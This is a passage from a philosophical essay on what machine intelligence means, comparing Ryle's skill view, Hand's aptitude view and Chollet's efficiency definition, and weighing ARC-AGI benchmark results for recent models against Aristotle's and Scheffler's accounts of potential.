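Bäckström and Gustafsson argue that Ryle meant the difference between skills and habits as one of category, and that no set of habits, however complicated, amounts to a skill. They quote his description of learning as becoming prepared for "variable calls within certain ranges". A child who can only recite the multiplication tables from beginning to end has barely begun to learn them. She should also be able to work out how many toes six people have.

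They consider a possible counterexample, a clown so gifted that he never had to learn to trip amusingly, though his tripping is still a skill. On their reading, Ryle doesn't require every skilled person to have learned the skill, only that it makes sense to ask when they learned it and who taught them. "I never had to learn" is an acceptable answer, whereas the question makes no sense about an automatic response. They admit that this is circular, because we need the ideas of skill and judgement to say what kind of learning we mean. They don't see that as a fault, since they aim to show how these concepts fit together, not to reduce one to another.

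Other critics doubt that the line between habit and skill is as sharp as Ryle makes it. Hertzberg accepts the regress argument but thinks that Ryle fails to distinguish two senses of "automatically". If a man goes to his room to dress for dinner and absent-mindedly gets into bed, we explain his mistake by saying that he acted automatically. When we say that someone does a familiar sum automatically, we mean that she can do it well enough not to need to pay attention. So acting without attention does not prove that a person lacks skill.

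Jeferson Huffermann, in *Correcting Ryle's Mistake* (2024), goes further and denies that any action is an exact copy of an earlier one. The physiologist Nikolai Bernstein found that professional blacksmiths moved their hammers along much the same path from blow to blow, while their joint angles varied a great deal. Huffermann concludes that habits and skills lie on a continuum. His evidence undermines a definition of habit as exact repetition, but it doesn't show that the blacksmith and the smoker adapt equally well to new circumstances. Adaptability seems to be the difference worth testing for in machines.

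### The chess engine and the language model

Ryle describes a drunkard at a chessboard who makes the one move that ruins his opponent's plan. The spectators put it down to luck if most of his moves break the rules or have nothing to do with the position, and if he wouldn't repeat the move in a similar situation, wouldn't applaud it from another player, and couldn't explain it.

Deep Blue passes most of these tests. Its moves are legal and fit the position, it would probably find a good move again, and it can evaluate its opponent's moves as well as its own. It does more than repeat itself, since chess games soon reach positions that nobody has played before. The comparison with the clock is imperfect because Ryle credits a clock's accuracy to the people responsible for it, whereas Deep Blue played better chess than the engineers who built it.

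Deep Blue did worse at learning from mistakes. If it lost, it would not play better next time unless someone changed the program. Some later engines are neural networks that train by playing against themselves. During training, each batch of games changes how the engine plays the next, much as Ryle requires of a skill, but once its weights are fixed, the engine can't learn from a defeat either. A finished engine can therefore handle great variety within chess, which goes well beyond drill, but it lacks the readiness to improve that Ryle thought essential to skill.

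A language model's training looks even more like drill, because an algorithm makes the same kind of correction over an enormous number of examples. But if a clown can be skilled without any rehearsal, a model might be skilled after a great deal of repetition. A better test is whether it can answer the question about toes. A model that gets a sum right only in a familiar wording is like the child reciting her tables, and the shortcuts that BERT used were much closer to habits than to skills. A model that can handle new numbers and odd wordings, and find the error in someone else's working, has most of what Ryle looks for. The same model can be skilled at arithmetic and have little more than a habit in something else.

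Language models also respond to correction better than finished chess engines do, since a model may stop making a mistake once a user points it out. But this learning usually ends with the conversation, so Ryle's remark that the skilled agent "is still learning" is true of the model only for a while.

Ryle counts a marksman's advice to his neighbour as evidence of skill, but this test works less well for language models than for people. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) argues that a model's explanations are poor evidence of skill because the model produces them fluently whether or not they reflect how it reached its answer. A human craftsman, by contrast, may be able to do the work but not explain it. Testers should therefore rely mainly on how well a model does the task. Ryle would probably agree, since he thought a foreign scholar could master the theory of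 English grammar and still speak less grammatically than an English child. But when the task is to explain or argue, testers should judge the explanation or argument as the performance.

Researchers can also look inside a model. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) argues that models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it. Roughly, this means that one inner structure causes a whole family of related answers, whether or not the system can state the rule they follow. Block's table would not have this kind of knowledge. According to the paper, the evidence that some models have it is convincing but preliminary.

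Ryle's tests can't make that distinction, because they all concern what an agent does or would do, and the table would pass any such test. A defender of the skill view can insist that the table only satisfies standards and never applies them, but must then explain what applying them involves beyond passing the tests. Tacit knowledge of the kind Davies describes might be part of the answer, though this departs somewhat from Ryle, who was suspicious of explaining intelligence by hidden states.

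One could also conclude that machines have no skills at all simply from how we use words for skill. Ryle said he was interested in words that are appropriate only to human beings, and Bäckström and Gustafsson add that calling a stone or a cat a great cook would be absurd, not just false. Calling a chess engine a skilful player may be equally absurd. But it makes sense to ask what a neural network learned from, how long it took and what it found difficult. Anyone who says this isn't learning in the full sense needs a reason other than that it is a machine.

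### White's three senses

The philosopher John White kept Ryle's link between intelligence and particular abilities but thought that the word "intelligence" has three related senses. Michael Hand, in *The concept of intelligence* (2007), quotes his definitions:

- Intelligence can be an innate capacity to acquire specific abilities. Its opposite is non-intelligence.
- It can be a specific learned capacity, such as speaking, swimming or driving. Its opposite is not having that capacity.
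- It can be the successful application of a specific capacity on a particular occasion. Its opposite is stupidity, which is a failure to apply a capacity that one has.

A newborn has intelligence in the innate sense before it has learned any of the skills that White lists. An accountant has capacities that she has learned, and she applies one successfully when she finds an error in a set of accounts. If she misses an obvious error because she is tired, she has been stupid on that occasion but hasn't lost her skill.

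Hand replies that the innate sense doesn't help us to say that one person is more intelligent than another, because everyone has the capacity to acquire abilities. This objection is weaker for machines, because a chess program that cannot learn lacks the capacity altogether, whereas an untrained network has something like it once we include the training procedure. White could also say that the capacity comes in degrees, but then comparing people would depend mostly on measuring those degrees, and he doesn't include a way to do that in his definition.

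### Hand's objections and Gingell's replies

Hand has three objections to Ryle himself. He takes Ryle to mean that an intelligent person is someone competent in some sphere of activity. John Gingell, in a reply with the same main title, *The concept of intelligence* (2007), thinks that Hand misreads Ryle, and also defends Ryle on some of the details.

**We call people intelligent without naming an activity.** If someone tells us that Dawn is competent, we can ask what she is competent at, but Hand says it would be out of place to ask what she is intelligent at. The philosopher Christopher Winch had cited "an intelligent footballer" in support of Ryle's view. Hand thinks the phrase means either that the man is a footballer who is also intelligent, just as he might also be bald, or that a general quality of his mind affects how he plays, as his courage might.

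Gingell accepts that people sometimes speak of intelligence in general, but they also speak of being intelligent at particular things, so we can't choose between the two uses by appealing to ordinary language. He argues that any evidence of someone's general intelligence would have to come from how they talk, work, play and so on, which is the same evidence that shows they are intelligent at particular things. He concludes that the particular use is basic. Some footballers are clever on the pitch and nowhere else, and even courage varies by activity, since a brave soldier may be a timid philosopher.

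Gingell is right that usage doesn't settle the matter. His argument from evidence is less convincing. A doctor judges a patient's general health from particular measurements, but it doesn't follow that "healthy" is just short for a list of them. Particular performances might be evidence of something general in the same way. Whether any such general thing exists is a factual question, and neither Hand's examples nor Gingell's can settle it.

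**Competence is neither sufficient nor necessary for intelligence.** Hand says it isn't sufficient because we also need to know how someone became competent. If two pupils can do the same algebra, but one learned it in a week and the other needed two years of help, that doesn't show they are equally intelligent. Competence isn't necessary because a child may show extraordinary intelligence in her first attempts at calculus, long before she understands it properly.

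Gingell answers that Ryle never analysed intelligence as competence, and the text supports him. Ryle says that doing something well is only part of what we mean by intelligence, and he uses the clock and the seal to show that it isn't enough. Gingell also has a good answer about the child. She may notice where her method fails and change it, like a marksman whose shots gradually get closer to the target, and Ryle already calls this kind of conduct intelligent.

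Gingell's correction of Hand's reading doesn't resolve the case of the two pupils. If both now do algebra with the same care and flexibility, Ryle's account gives no reason to call one more intelligent at it. Hand would still call the quick learner more intelligent, because he takes intelligence to be an aptitude for activities that involve a lot of theorising. So Hand and Ryle still disagree about whether the history of a skill matters.

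A person who has never learned chess is not a stupid chess player. But if intelligence were competence, lacking a competence would be stupidity, and everyone would be stupid at everything they had never tried. Gingell has no separate reply to this objection, though it loses much of its force if Ryle didn't equate intelligence with competence. Ryle could add that someone who doesn't know chess isn't playing it stupidly, because he isn't playing it.

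White's third sense offers another way to avoid the problem, since it reserves "stupid" for people who fail to use an ability they have. Hand objects that this explains stupid decisions but not stupid people, and White does regard talk of congenital stupidity as confused. Hand is right that people talk of congenital stupidity, though they could be wrong to. His objection does succeed against the simple idea that stupidity is a lack of skill.

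The distinction is useful for machines. Deep Blue can't hold a conversation, but it would be odd to call it a stupid conversationalist, because it has no conversational skill to misuse. A language model that gets a sum wrong when it normally gets it right has failed in the way White describes. A benchmark that counts both as wrong answers doesn't distinguish lacking a skill from misusing it.

### More skill and more skills

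The skill view makes some comparisons between machines easy. If one engine regularly beats another and handles a wider range of positions, it has more skill at chess. If one system reliably proves theorems that another can't, without relying on memorised proofs, it has more skill at proof. Ryle would also consider how each deals with its own mistakes. But if one system is better at chess and another is better at proof, the view doesn't settle which is more intelligent overall. In a later paper, which Gingell quotes, Ryle pointed out that an ingenious punster might be a silly driver.

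Counting skills doesn't show which of two machines is more intelligent, because Ryle's account gives no way to tell where one skill ends and the next begins. Suppose one machine plays chess, draughts and go, and another only proves theorems. The first leads by three skills to one if proof counts as a single skill, but trails by three to four if we divide proof into algebra, geometry, number theory and logic.

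Sometimes the count doesn't depend on how we divide skills up. If a developer trains a language model to play bridge, and it gets no worse at anything else, it has all its old skills and a new one. Even so, it is doubtful that the model is now more intelligent overall. Few people would say that a woman had become more intelligent just because she had learned bridge. On the skill view, we can make the smaller claim that she is now intelligent in one more activity.

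We would need more than a list of skills to say that one agent is more intelligent overall than another. We could weight each activity by how much it matters and total the results, but the total would then depend on the weights, as it did for agents A and B. We could look for evidence that many skills have a common source, so that doing well at bridge is a sign of something that also helps with algebra and accounts. Or we could ask how much practice each agent needed, but we would then be measuring how easily it learns as well as what it has learned.

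The children who beat Deep Blue at an unfamiliar variant of chess show why skill alone may not be enough to explain intelligence. They have no expertise in chess, so they may be using more general skills, such as following instructions and thinking ahead. But if we explain their win by a skill at playing games they have never seen before, that skill is very close to the ability to learn.

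## Intelligence as ease of learning

If the children beat Deep Blue because they can learn new rules and it can't, then intelligence may be ease of learning. An agent's present skills would then be only a clue to how easily it learned them.

### Hand's aptitude for theory

Hand defends this view of human intelligence, which he takes to be a kind of aptitude. Tim has an aptitude for football if he picks up its skills easily, and a coach can often see this long before Tim plays well. Someone without the aptitude may still learn to play well, but will find it harder.

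Some aptitudes are general. A good pianist may be unable to play the flute, yet some people quickly learn any instrument they try, and we call them musical. Hand thinks intelligence is a general aptitude of this kind for activities that involve a lot of theorising. His "theories" include plans, rules, excuses and anecdotes as well as hypotheses and proofs. An intelligent person will therefore have a clear advantage in learning medicine or chess, but little or none in learning a routine factory job.

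If intelligence is ease of learning, the two algebra pupils can differ in intelligence even though they now have the same skill, and a pupil can be an able underachiever, who would learn easily but hasn't learned much. Both cases are puzzling if intelligence is skill. The concept also helps teachers. If they know how quickly a class learns, they can plan when to move on, and if a normally quick pupil gets stuck, they can ask whether their explanation was at fault.

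Hand concludes that intelligence tests cannot measure intelligence, because a one-off test shows what someone can do today and not how hard it was to learn. This seems too strong. If two children have had the same lessons, a difference in their scores is some evidence that one learned more easily, and in a dynamic test the examiner can watch them learn. Hand's objection is more serious for machines, since two language models may have had very different training.

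Gingell replies that talk of aptitude makes sense only in a particular context, and that aptitudes vary enormously between activities. Hand agrees that some pupils have a talent for history and none for mathematics, and says that such people don't fit on a scale from low to high intelligence. He thinks that many others do, but his only evidence is the everyday observation that the "brains" and the "jocks" at school form separate groups of friends.

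Gingell also thinks Hand is wrong to single out theorising, because good conversation seems to need no theory at all. A friend of his, already a good conversationalist, sent off for a course on conversation that told him to become an expert on some topic and bring it up at every opportunity, which is likely to drive people away. Hand could reply that good conversationalists tell stories and explain things, which he counts as theorising. But if anecdotes are theories, it is hard to find an activity that involves no theorising, as Hand admits, and he has no way to measure how much each activity involves.

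Gingell also objects that intelligence can't be theorising, because people can theorise intelligently or stupidly. This doesn't refute Hand, who identifies intelligence with an aptitude for theorising, not with theorising itself. Gingell is more persuasive when he points out that some people are bad at theory but good in practice. Someone who quickly learns to fix any engine but can't explain how engines work still learns easily, and it seems arbitrary to deny that this is intelligence.

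We could drop Hand's restriction to theory and keep the idea of ease, but we would then need to say whether ease means learning in few lessons, in little time or with little effort. Ease may also reflect earlier teaching, since a pupil who learns algebra in a week may have had a tutor the year before.

### How developers can buy skill

The tutor problem is much worse with machines. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) argues that we can infer intelligence from a person's skill at chess because nobody is born knowing chess, so a skilled player must have been good at learning. He says we can't infer the same about a machine, because its developers can give it almost any level of skill by building in knowledge or supplying more data.

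Deep Blue's developers built in its knowledge of chess, but a system can also gain skill from data. Chollet describes a program that stores a huge number of game situations with a good move for each, and in a new situation copies the move from the most similar stored one. With enough stored situations it could play any video game well, but adding more would never help it with situations of a different kind. OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2 with only 16 of its more than 100 characters, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players. Within days of its release to the public, players who weren't champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

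Chollet compares a finished program to the ink and paper of a written proof, because the intelligence was in the process that produced it. This gives him an answer to Block's lookup table that people who look only at capabilities can't give. The table has every reply built in, so it has nothing left to learn.

### The parts of Chollet's definition

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills over a scope of tasks, with respect to priors, experience and generalisation difficulty.

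The *scope* is the set of tasks that count, each with a value ω for how much it matters. Chollet would compare machines with people on tasks that matter to people, rather than on a universal scale like Legg and Hutter's. He cites the No Free Lunch theorem, which implies that any two optimisation methods do equally well on average over every possible problem, so one can be better than another only on a selection of problems. Human intelligence is specialised too. People easily find a near-shortest route through a small set of points, but do badly at finding the longest. The ranking of machines and people then depends on someone's choice of tasks and values, much as Υ depended on the choice of weights.

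*Priors* are the relevant information that a system has before it starts on a task. Chollet measures them with Kolmogorov complexity, K. Let S be the shortest program that does the task well enough, and let K(S | system) be the length of the shortest program that produces S when it can draw on the contents of the system. Priors are then

P = [K(S) − K(S | system at the start)] / K(S)

which is the share of the solution that the system already contains. Knowledge that has nothing to do with the task hardly affects P.

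*Experience*, E, is the relevant new information that the system receives while it learns. At each step of training, Chollet calculates how much the data could have shortened the remaining description of S, then adds up these amounts and divides by K(S). If a fast learner has everything it needs after ten steps, the next ninety don't count against it, though they do count against a slow learner that needed them.

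*Generalisation difficulty*, GD, depends on how far the task goes beyond the training. Suppose a learner is told that the right label for −0.75 is "false" and the right label for 0.15 is "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if positive", but the right label for −0.1 is also "true". A longer program that remembers both cases and copies the label of the nearest one would get this right. GD is the share of S that someone would still have to supply if they already had the system and the shortest program that makes no mistakes in training. If that program also works after training, GD is zero.

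Each task then contributes

ω × skill × GD / (P + E)

and the system's intelligence is the average contribution over the scope. The full formula also takes account of chance, so that a system scores lower if its training only sometimes succeeds. Juliani, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022), in *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence*, put the idea more simply. If two agents learn a task equally well, the more intelligent one is the one that needed less experience, knowledge or built-in structure. They suggest that chimpanzees are less intelligent than people at least in this respect, because they can learn sign language but do so much more slowly.

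Under Chollet's formula, an agent that could already do everything would have a generalization difficulty of zero on every task, and so no intelligence. Giving a machine useful knowledge can lower its score while making it better at every task in the scope. Chollet accepts this because he thinks skill and intelligence are different, but it means that his score doesn't measure what a machine can do for someone today.

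### Three learners with the same score

Ada, Ben and Cleo all reach the same score on a new game. We measure their priors and experience in arbitrary units, assume the game is equally difficult for all three, and set skill times difficulty at 1,000 for each.

| | Priors | Experience | Total | Intelligence (1,000 / total) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 10 | 50 | 60 | 16.7 |
| Ben | 10 | 5,000 | 5,010 | 0.2 |
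| Cleo | 500 | 2 | 502 | 2.0 |

Ada ranks highest because she reached the same score with the least information overall. Cleo learns quickest, and anyone who only watched the three play would say she had the greatest aptitude, but she started with nearly everything she needed. Cleo would probably do even worse under Chollet's full formula, because her knowledge also makes the game less difficult for her.

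So Chollet's measure differs from plain ease of learning. The woman who speaks French may learn Italian in half the time her neighbour needs, and he may still be the better learner once we allow for her head start. This correction makes sense when we want to predict how they would do with Turkish, where her French is little help, but it would be a mistake when hiring someone who has to speak Italian by next month.

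### The ARC-AGI tests

Nobody can calculate Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so Chollet designed a test that tries to hold priors and experience roughly constant. Each task in the test, ARC-AGI-1 (2019), shows about three pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by completing a symmetrical pattern. The test-taker then gets a new first grid and has to produce the second exactly. The rules are meant to require only "core knowledge", the ideas about objects, goals, small numbers and geometry that some psychologists think people are born with. Every task is different, and the organisers keep some secret.

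Three people with high IQs tried the original tasks, and at least one of them solved each task. The winning entry in a 2020 competition solved only about 20%, using brute-force search. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's account of how slowly language models improved, from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. Then OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% in December 2024, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation.

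According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), most of these puzzles needed only one or two steps of reasoning, which made them vulnerable to brute-force search. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, kept the format but used rules with more steps, to isolate more complex reasoning. The organisers tested the tasks on more than 400 untrained people. An average task took people about 300 seconds, compared with 30 in the first version.

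ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with games (*ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a few controls, but no instructions and no stated goal. The player has to explore, work out the rules, decide what would count as winning and plan how to get there. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If a typical successful person finishes a level in 10 actions and a machine takes 20, the machine gets (10/20)², or 25%, for that level. If it takes 100, it gets 1%. Thinking between moves does not affect the score. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) had presented this as the first way to formally compare the learning efficiency of people and AI. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only games that at least two of them completed. So "humans can solve 100%"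 means that some people completed each game, and a typical person might well fail several.

| Version | What it was meant to isolate | An early AI score | GPT-6.2, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Finding a new rule from a few examples | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Reasoning with several steps or rules | 24% (best competition entry, 2025) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learning by exploring, without a stated goal | 0.5% (best model in March 2026) | 100% |

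The last column comes from results published on November 17 by ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded to run the tests. Two other models released that month, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 99.1% and 97.7% on the games. The best score in July had been 30.2%, and in September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on what the surrounding software let it retain. Chollet said progress had been twice as fast as he predicted, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026).

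ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in the more favourable setup, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before launching the games, the designers had expected machines to keep needing more actions than people even when they won.

### Efficient learning, or more computing and training

Pfister and Jud (2025), in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, deny that o3's score of 87.5% was a sign of intelligence. The puzzles come with solved examples, so a solver can try enormous numbers of combinations of simple operations and check each one against the examples before answering. Pfister and Jud think o3 did this, at an estimated cost of $346,000. For most problems outside the test, a solver can't check solutions in advance. Chollet saw the result as a real but limited advance. Willison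 (2025) quotes his view that passing the first version of the test shows "non-zero fluid intelligence" but gives little indication of how much.

Chollet's formula penalizes a learner for needing more information but not for using more computing power, so someone who thinks about three examples for a year can be as intelligent as someone who needs a minute. Chollet mentions efficiency in computation, time and energy as alternatives, and a critic who prefers one of those will be less impressed by recent scores. Astra's 99.9% cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 a game, while the testers paid people about $13 per game attempted. If o3 started with a ready-made set of operations, however, the formula does count those against it, as priors.

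Extra training is a more serious rival explanation for the puzzle scores. A developer can have a model invent puzzles similar to the public ones, check its solutions automatically, train it on the reasoning that worked, and repeat this millions of times. *ARC-AGI-3* gives some evidence that training had covered the puzzles well, intentionally or not. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think matched colours to numbers as the test does, although its prompt mentioned neither the test nor this matching.

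The November results support the same conclusion. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on the first set of puzzles and 81.7% on the second, but only 2.6% on the games. A generally efficient learner should have transferred more of its skill to the games, though trouble remembering a long game may explain part of the gap.

It is harder to get a high score on the games through practice or brute force, because the secret games are deliberately unlike the public ones and trying everything uses up actions. But people can still do some of the learning for the machine. With special software from researchers at Duke University, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game, but on another it scored 0% with or without the software. For this reason, the official leaderboard excludes software designed for the games.

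Early models may also have failed for reasons other than slow learning. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes an experiment in which Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level of five public games when they were converted to text, though it had scored only 0.4% on the official test. The comparison is rough because the secret games are harder than the public ones and text can't reproduce all of the games' spatial logic. Still, some of the later improvement may have been in handling the grids.

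Even so, a model that finishes unfamiliar games in half the usual number of actions is learning something from very little play, since luck and brute force are poor explanations of that result. The test doesn't measure how much the model knew beforehand, so we can't tell whether it is more like Ada or Cleo. Neither models nor people seem to rely on core knowledge alone. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026), 64 people thought aloud while playing the public games. In about 26% of their successful attempts, they compared the game to something familiar, such as a pipe from the Mario games. Language models did so in about 22% of theirs, and one of them related a game to peg solitaire. The models also recognised 7% to 11% of the mechanisms before seeing them work, compared with 4% for people.

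The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, which many real tasks lack. ARC Prize says that Astra's results don't make it AGI, and Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, argues that the key question is how robust its abilities are. The scores are better evidence of how quickly Astra learns small, well-defined worlds than of how well it learns in general.

### Whether pretraining is experience or priors

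Pretraining is a language model's first stage of training on text. In Chollet's formula, it counts as part of the model's priors if we measure learning from the start of a new game, but as experience if we measure from when the model's weights were random.

The choice matters even though the formula adds priors to experience, because it measures priors by what the system has kept and experience by what the system received. If a network had to see a useful fact 100 times before learning it, that fact may count up to 100 times as experience but only once as a prior. A wasteful training process therefore looks much more efficient if we start measuring after training ends.

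We have to make the same choice with people. An adult who tries an ARC-AGI-3 game has decades of experience, often including other video games. It would be unfair to count the model's pretraining but ignore the adult's experience. We can compare a trained model with an adult, or an untrained network with a newborn, and the results may differ. The best trained models now learn these games in fewer actions than most of the people who finish them, but an untrained network needs far more words to learn a language than any child hears. A claim that machines learn faster or slower than people is therefore unclear unless it specifies the comparison.

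Pretraining may also improve how a model learns. Chollet separates knowledge about the world from assumptions about how to learn, and says that these assumptions shouldn't count against a learner because they are part of its intelligence. He admits that the line between the two is subjective. Suppose a model has learned to try one control at a time and note what changes. If this helps only with games on a grid, it seems fair to call it knowledge. If it also helps the model debug a program or plan an experiment, then the model has become better at learning, and training has made it more intelligent as well as more knowledgeable.

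### Learning within a conversation

Chollet calls a trained network with fixed weights a "skill program", the product of an intelligent process rather than something intelligent itself. This description fits a chess engine well but a language model less well, because the language model keeps learning within a conversation.

Astra kept notes on the games in its own shorthand, recording where things were, how they interacted and what it planned to do. When ARC Prize let it run code, it wrote a small program to navigate a maze, then others to handle combat and moving guards, and checked its predictions against what happened. On Chollet's account, producing programs like these is what an intelligent system does. His definition doesn't require learning to change the weights, so it makes more sense to treat the model and its working text together as the learner, and the notes and programs as what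 it has learned.

This also helps to explain why memory affects the scores so much. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official test. According to The Decoder, the software had discarded the model's reasoning after every action, and OpenAI claimed that the model beat the 30.2% scored by Anthropic's Opus 5 once its reasoning stayed available. Astra scored 62.7% when it could keep only the notes it wrote, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning.

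The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the software for the higher score. But the harness let the model keep what it had already worked out and, unlike the Duke software, wasn't designed for the games. A person who had to start every move with only a page of notes would also do worse, and we wouldn't conclude that her usual results came from her memory rather than from her. The higher score didn't take more computing either. On the games Astra solved in both setups, it produced about half as much text when it could keep its reasoning.

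Chollet's formula doesn't measure whether a model retains what it learns after the conversation ends, because he assumes, for simplicity, that a system starts every task from the same initial state. If two learners each need 50 units of experience to master a game, they get the same score even if one remembers it and the other forgets it overnight. After playing on ten different days, the forgetful learner has used 500 units and the other still only 50. Hand's teacher would notice the difference within a week, since a pupil who repeatedly needs the same lesson doesn't learn easily.

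Forgetting also stops learning from building on itself. The accountant learns at an ordinary pace, but what she learned in one year made the next year's work easier. A model with fixed weights starts each conversation no quicker to learn than it was at the start of the last one. Good notes can make up for some of this if the model can find the right ones and they contain what it needs. For now it seems best to report both how quickly a system learns within a session and how much of that learning it can still use later.

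### The slow learner who ends up best

Two systems are learning to diagnose illnesses, and neither starts with any relevant knowledge. The faster learner scores 80 after 20 units of experience and 85 after 30, then stops improving. The slower one needs 100 units to score 80, but it scores 95 after 400.

If a score of 80 is good enough, the fast system is five times as efficient and so, with difficulty equal, five times as intelligent. If the job requires 90, only the slow system can do it. Chollet says that a fair comparison needs a level of skill that both can reach, so their intelligence can't be compared at 90. He also has a version of the formula that rates each system at its own best, which gives the fast system 85/30, or about 2.8, and the slow one 95/400, or about 0.24. The slow system rates higher only if a score of 95 is worth about twelve times as much as a score of 85, as it might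 be in diagnosing a rare and deadly disease.

A learner can also be slow because it is taking in more than it currently needs. The program that stored both labelled numbers was longer than the rule "true if positive", but it was better prepared for the next case. If the slow system is doing this, a test with unusual patients should reveal it, and the slow system may then do better than the fast one by Chollet's own standard.

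If it is simply slow, both Hand and Chollet have to say that the better diagnostician is the less intelligent of the two. They can defend this, since we often say that someone succeeded through persistence rather than brilliance. People who still want to call the slow system more intelligent are probably thinking of what it could eventually become, which is different from how easily it gets there.

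## Intelligence as potential and as a gift

If we call the slow diagnostic system more intelligent while it is still behind, we are judging it by its potential. Parents and teachers often judge children this way.

Calling intelligence a gift adds the claim that a person's potential is inborn. A pupil may have great potential in mathematics because she was born with something other pupils lack, or because her parents have played number games with her since she was two. Her potential is just as real in the second case, but it comes from early learning rather than from a gift.

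### Aristotle's levels and Kenny's capacity for capacities

In *On the Soul*, Aristotle distinguishes three ways of being "a knower". A man who has never studied grammar is a knower in the sense that human beings are the kind of creature that can learn it. A man who has studied it can use his knowledge whenever he likes, as long as nothing prevents him. A man who is recognising a letter as an A is actually using his knowledge.

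Moving up from one level to the next involves two sorts of change. Getting from ignorance to knowledge takes instruction and repeated alteration of the learner. Starting to use knowledge one already has is hardly an alteration at all, and Aristotle thinks it absurd to say that a builder is altered when he builds a house. Earlier in *De Anima*, he compares having knowledge without using it to being asleep.

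Aristotle points out that Greek had no separate names for the two kinds of potentiality, even though a boy and a grown man may each become a general in different senses. English speakers similarly say that the infant who could learn French and the woman who knows it but is sitting silently on the train both "can" speak it, though the infant has potential and the woman has a capability.

The philosopher Anthony Kenny uses the lowest of these levels to define the mind. His 1970s lecture *The Origin of the Soul* describes the mind as the capacity to acquire intellectual abilities. An ability such as knowing English is itself a capacity, so the mind is "a capacity for capacities", and babies have minds even though they can't yet do anything intellectual. Kenny (2013) later defined the intellect as the capacity to acquire and exercise such abilities, which includes Aristotle's higher levels too.

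Kenny also warns against confusing a capacity with its exercise or its vehicle. Whisky in the bottle has the capacity to intoxicate, but exercises it only after someone drinks it. The vehicle is the alcohol, the ingredient that gives whisky this capacity. It makes sense to weigh the alcohol, but not the capacity. In a trained language model, the vehicle is mainly the weights, and a benchmark records some of the exercise. The number of weights and the benchmark scores are not themselves the model's capacity, though both may be good evidence of it.

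The five cases occupy different levels, and most of them occupy more than one.

| | Could still learn | Can do already |
|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Nothing, unless someone changes the program | Play chess |
| Trained language model | A good deal within a conversation, and more with further training | Write, calculate, program and so on |
| Untrained network | Much of what the trained model can do, if someone trains it | Nothing useful |
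| Newborn | Language, games and most other human skills | See, hear and feel |
| Accountant | New things, at an ordinary pace | Bookkeeping, and whatever else she has learned |

The newborn has an entry in the last column because Aristotle thought perception skips a level. An animal is born with working senses, as if it had already learned to use them, and needs only something to see or hear.

Whether the untrained network belongs on the lowest level is less clear. In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle denies that earth is potentially a statue, because it must first turn into bronze. The network may be more like earth than bronze. A child learns from people who happen to be talking nearby, but the network can't learn from text until engineers attach a procedure that adjusts its weights. So the potential seems to belong to the network and its training procedure together, whereas the newborn already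 has its own way of learning.

Kenny would not put any of the machines on these levels. By intellectual activities he means operating with symbols, and he argues that a computer's symbols have meaning only because people give it to them. This objection to machine minds would apply equally to any machine, whatever its potential, so it doesn't affect comparisons of what different machines could come to do.

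### Whether potential is fixed

A teacher who calls a girl a potential mathematician could mean any of three things that the philosopher of education Israel Scheffler (1985) distinguished in *Of Human Potential*. She may mean only that nothing, such as an illness or a poor diet, is preventing the girl from becoming a mathematician. Scheffler calls this a capacity. She may be predicting that the girl is likely to become one if certain conditions hold, as a doctor does when calling someone a potential heart attack victim. Scheffler calls this a propensity. Or she may mean that the girl would probably become a mathematician if she chose to and did what was necessary. Scheffler calls this a capability to become, which is different from being capable of mathematics now.

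An untrained network has potential in the first two senses, since nothing in its design prevents it from learning to write, and it probably will learn if engineers train it in the usual way. The third sense hardly applies, because the network can't choose to study. It may apply a little better to a trained model that decides to keep notes on a game or write itself a practice problem.

Scheffler mainly argues against the belief that potential is fixed, which he traces to Aristotle, for whom an acorn has its natural end within it and only needs to grow towards it. In all three of Scheffler's senses, potential depends on conditions that people can change. Glasses may remove an obstacle, a new teacher may make success more likely, and learning algebra gives the girl a potential to learn calculus that she didn't have the year before. Believing that potential is fixed can do harm. When one schoolteacher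 asked a specialist for help planning lessons for a struggling boy, the specialist said the most the boy could hope for in life was to learn how to count out change.

He also denies that all of a person's potentials can be realised together, or that all of them are good. A pupil who could become a surgeon or a concert violinist will probably have to choose, and the same pupil could perhaps become a criminal. This makes it hard to add up someone's potential, because it is unclear whether the surgeon and the violinist should both count if she can only be one of them. The same problem arises for a network that could learn either chess or translation but is too small to learn both well.

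David Wechsler, the psychologist behind some of the most widely used intelligence tests, said in 1935 that "capacity" generally means cubical contents, or volume, as in the capacity of the lungs. He went on to treat capacity, in psychology, as practically the same as ability. Genetics and Human Agency's *David Wechsler on cognitive capacity* quotes him and objects that the capacity of a car's trunk is how much it can hold, not how many suitcases are in it today. An IQ score measures what someone can do now, like a count of the suitcases, but calling it a capacity tempts people to think it measures how much more they could do. The article's author was still looking for a good example of a tester who could establish that someone with a poor score had the potential to do much better.

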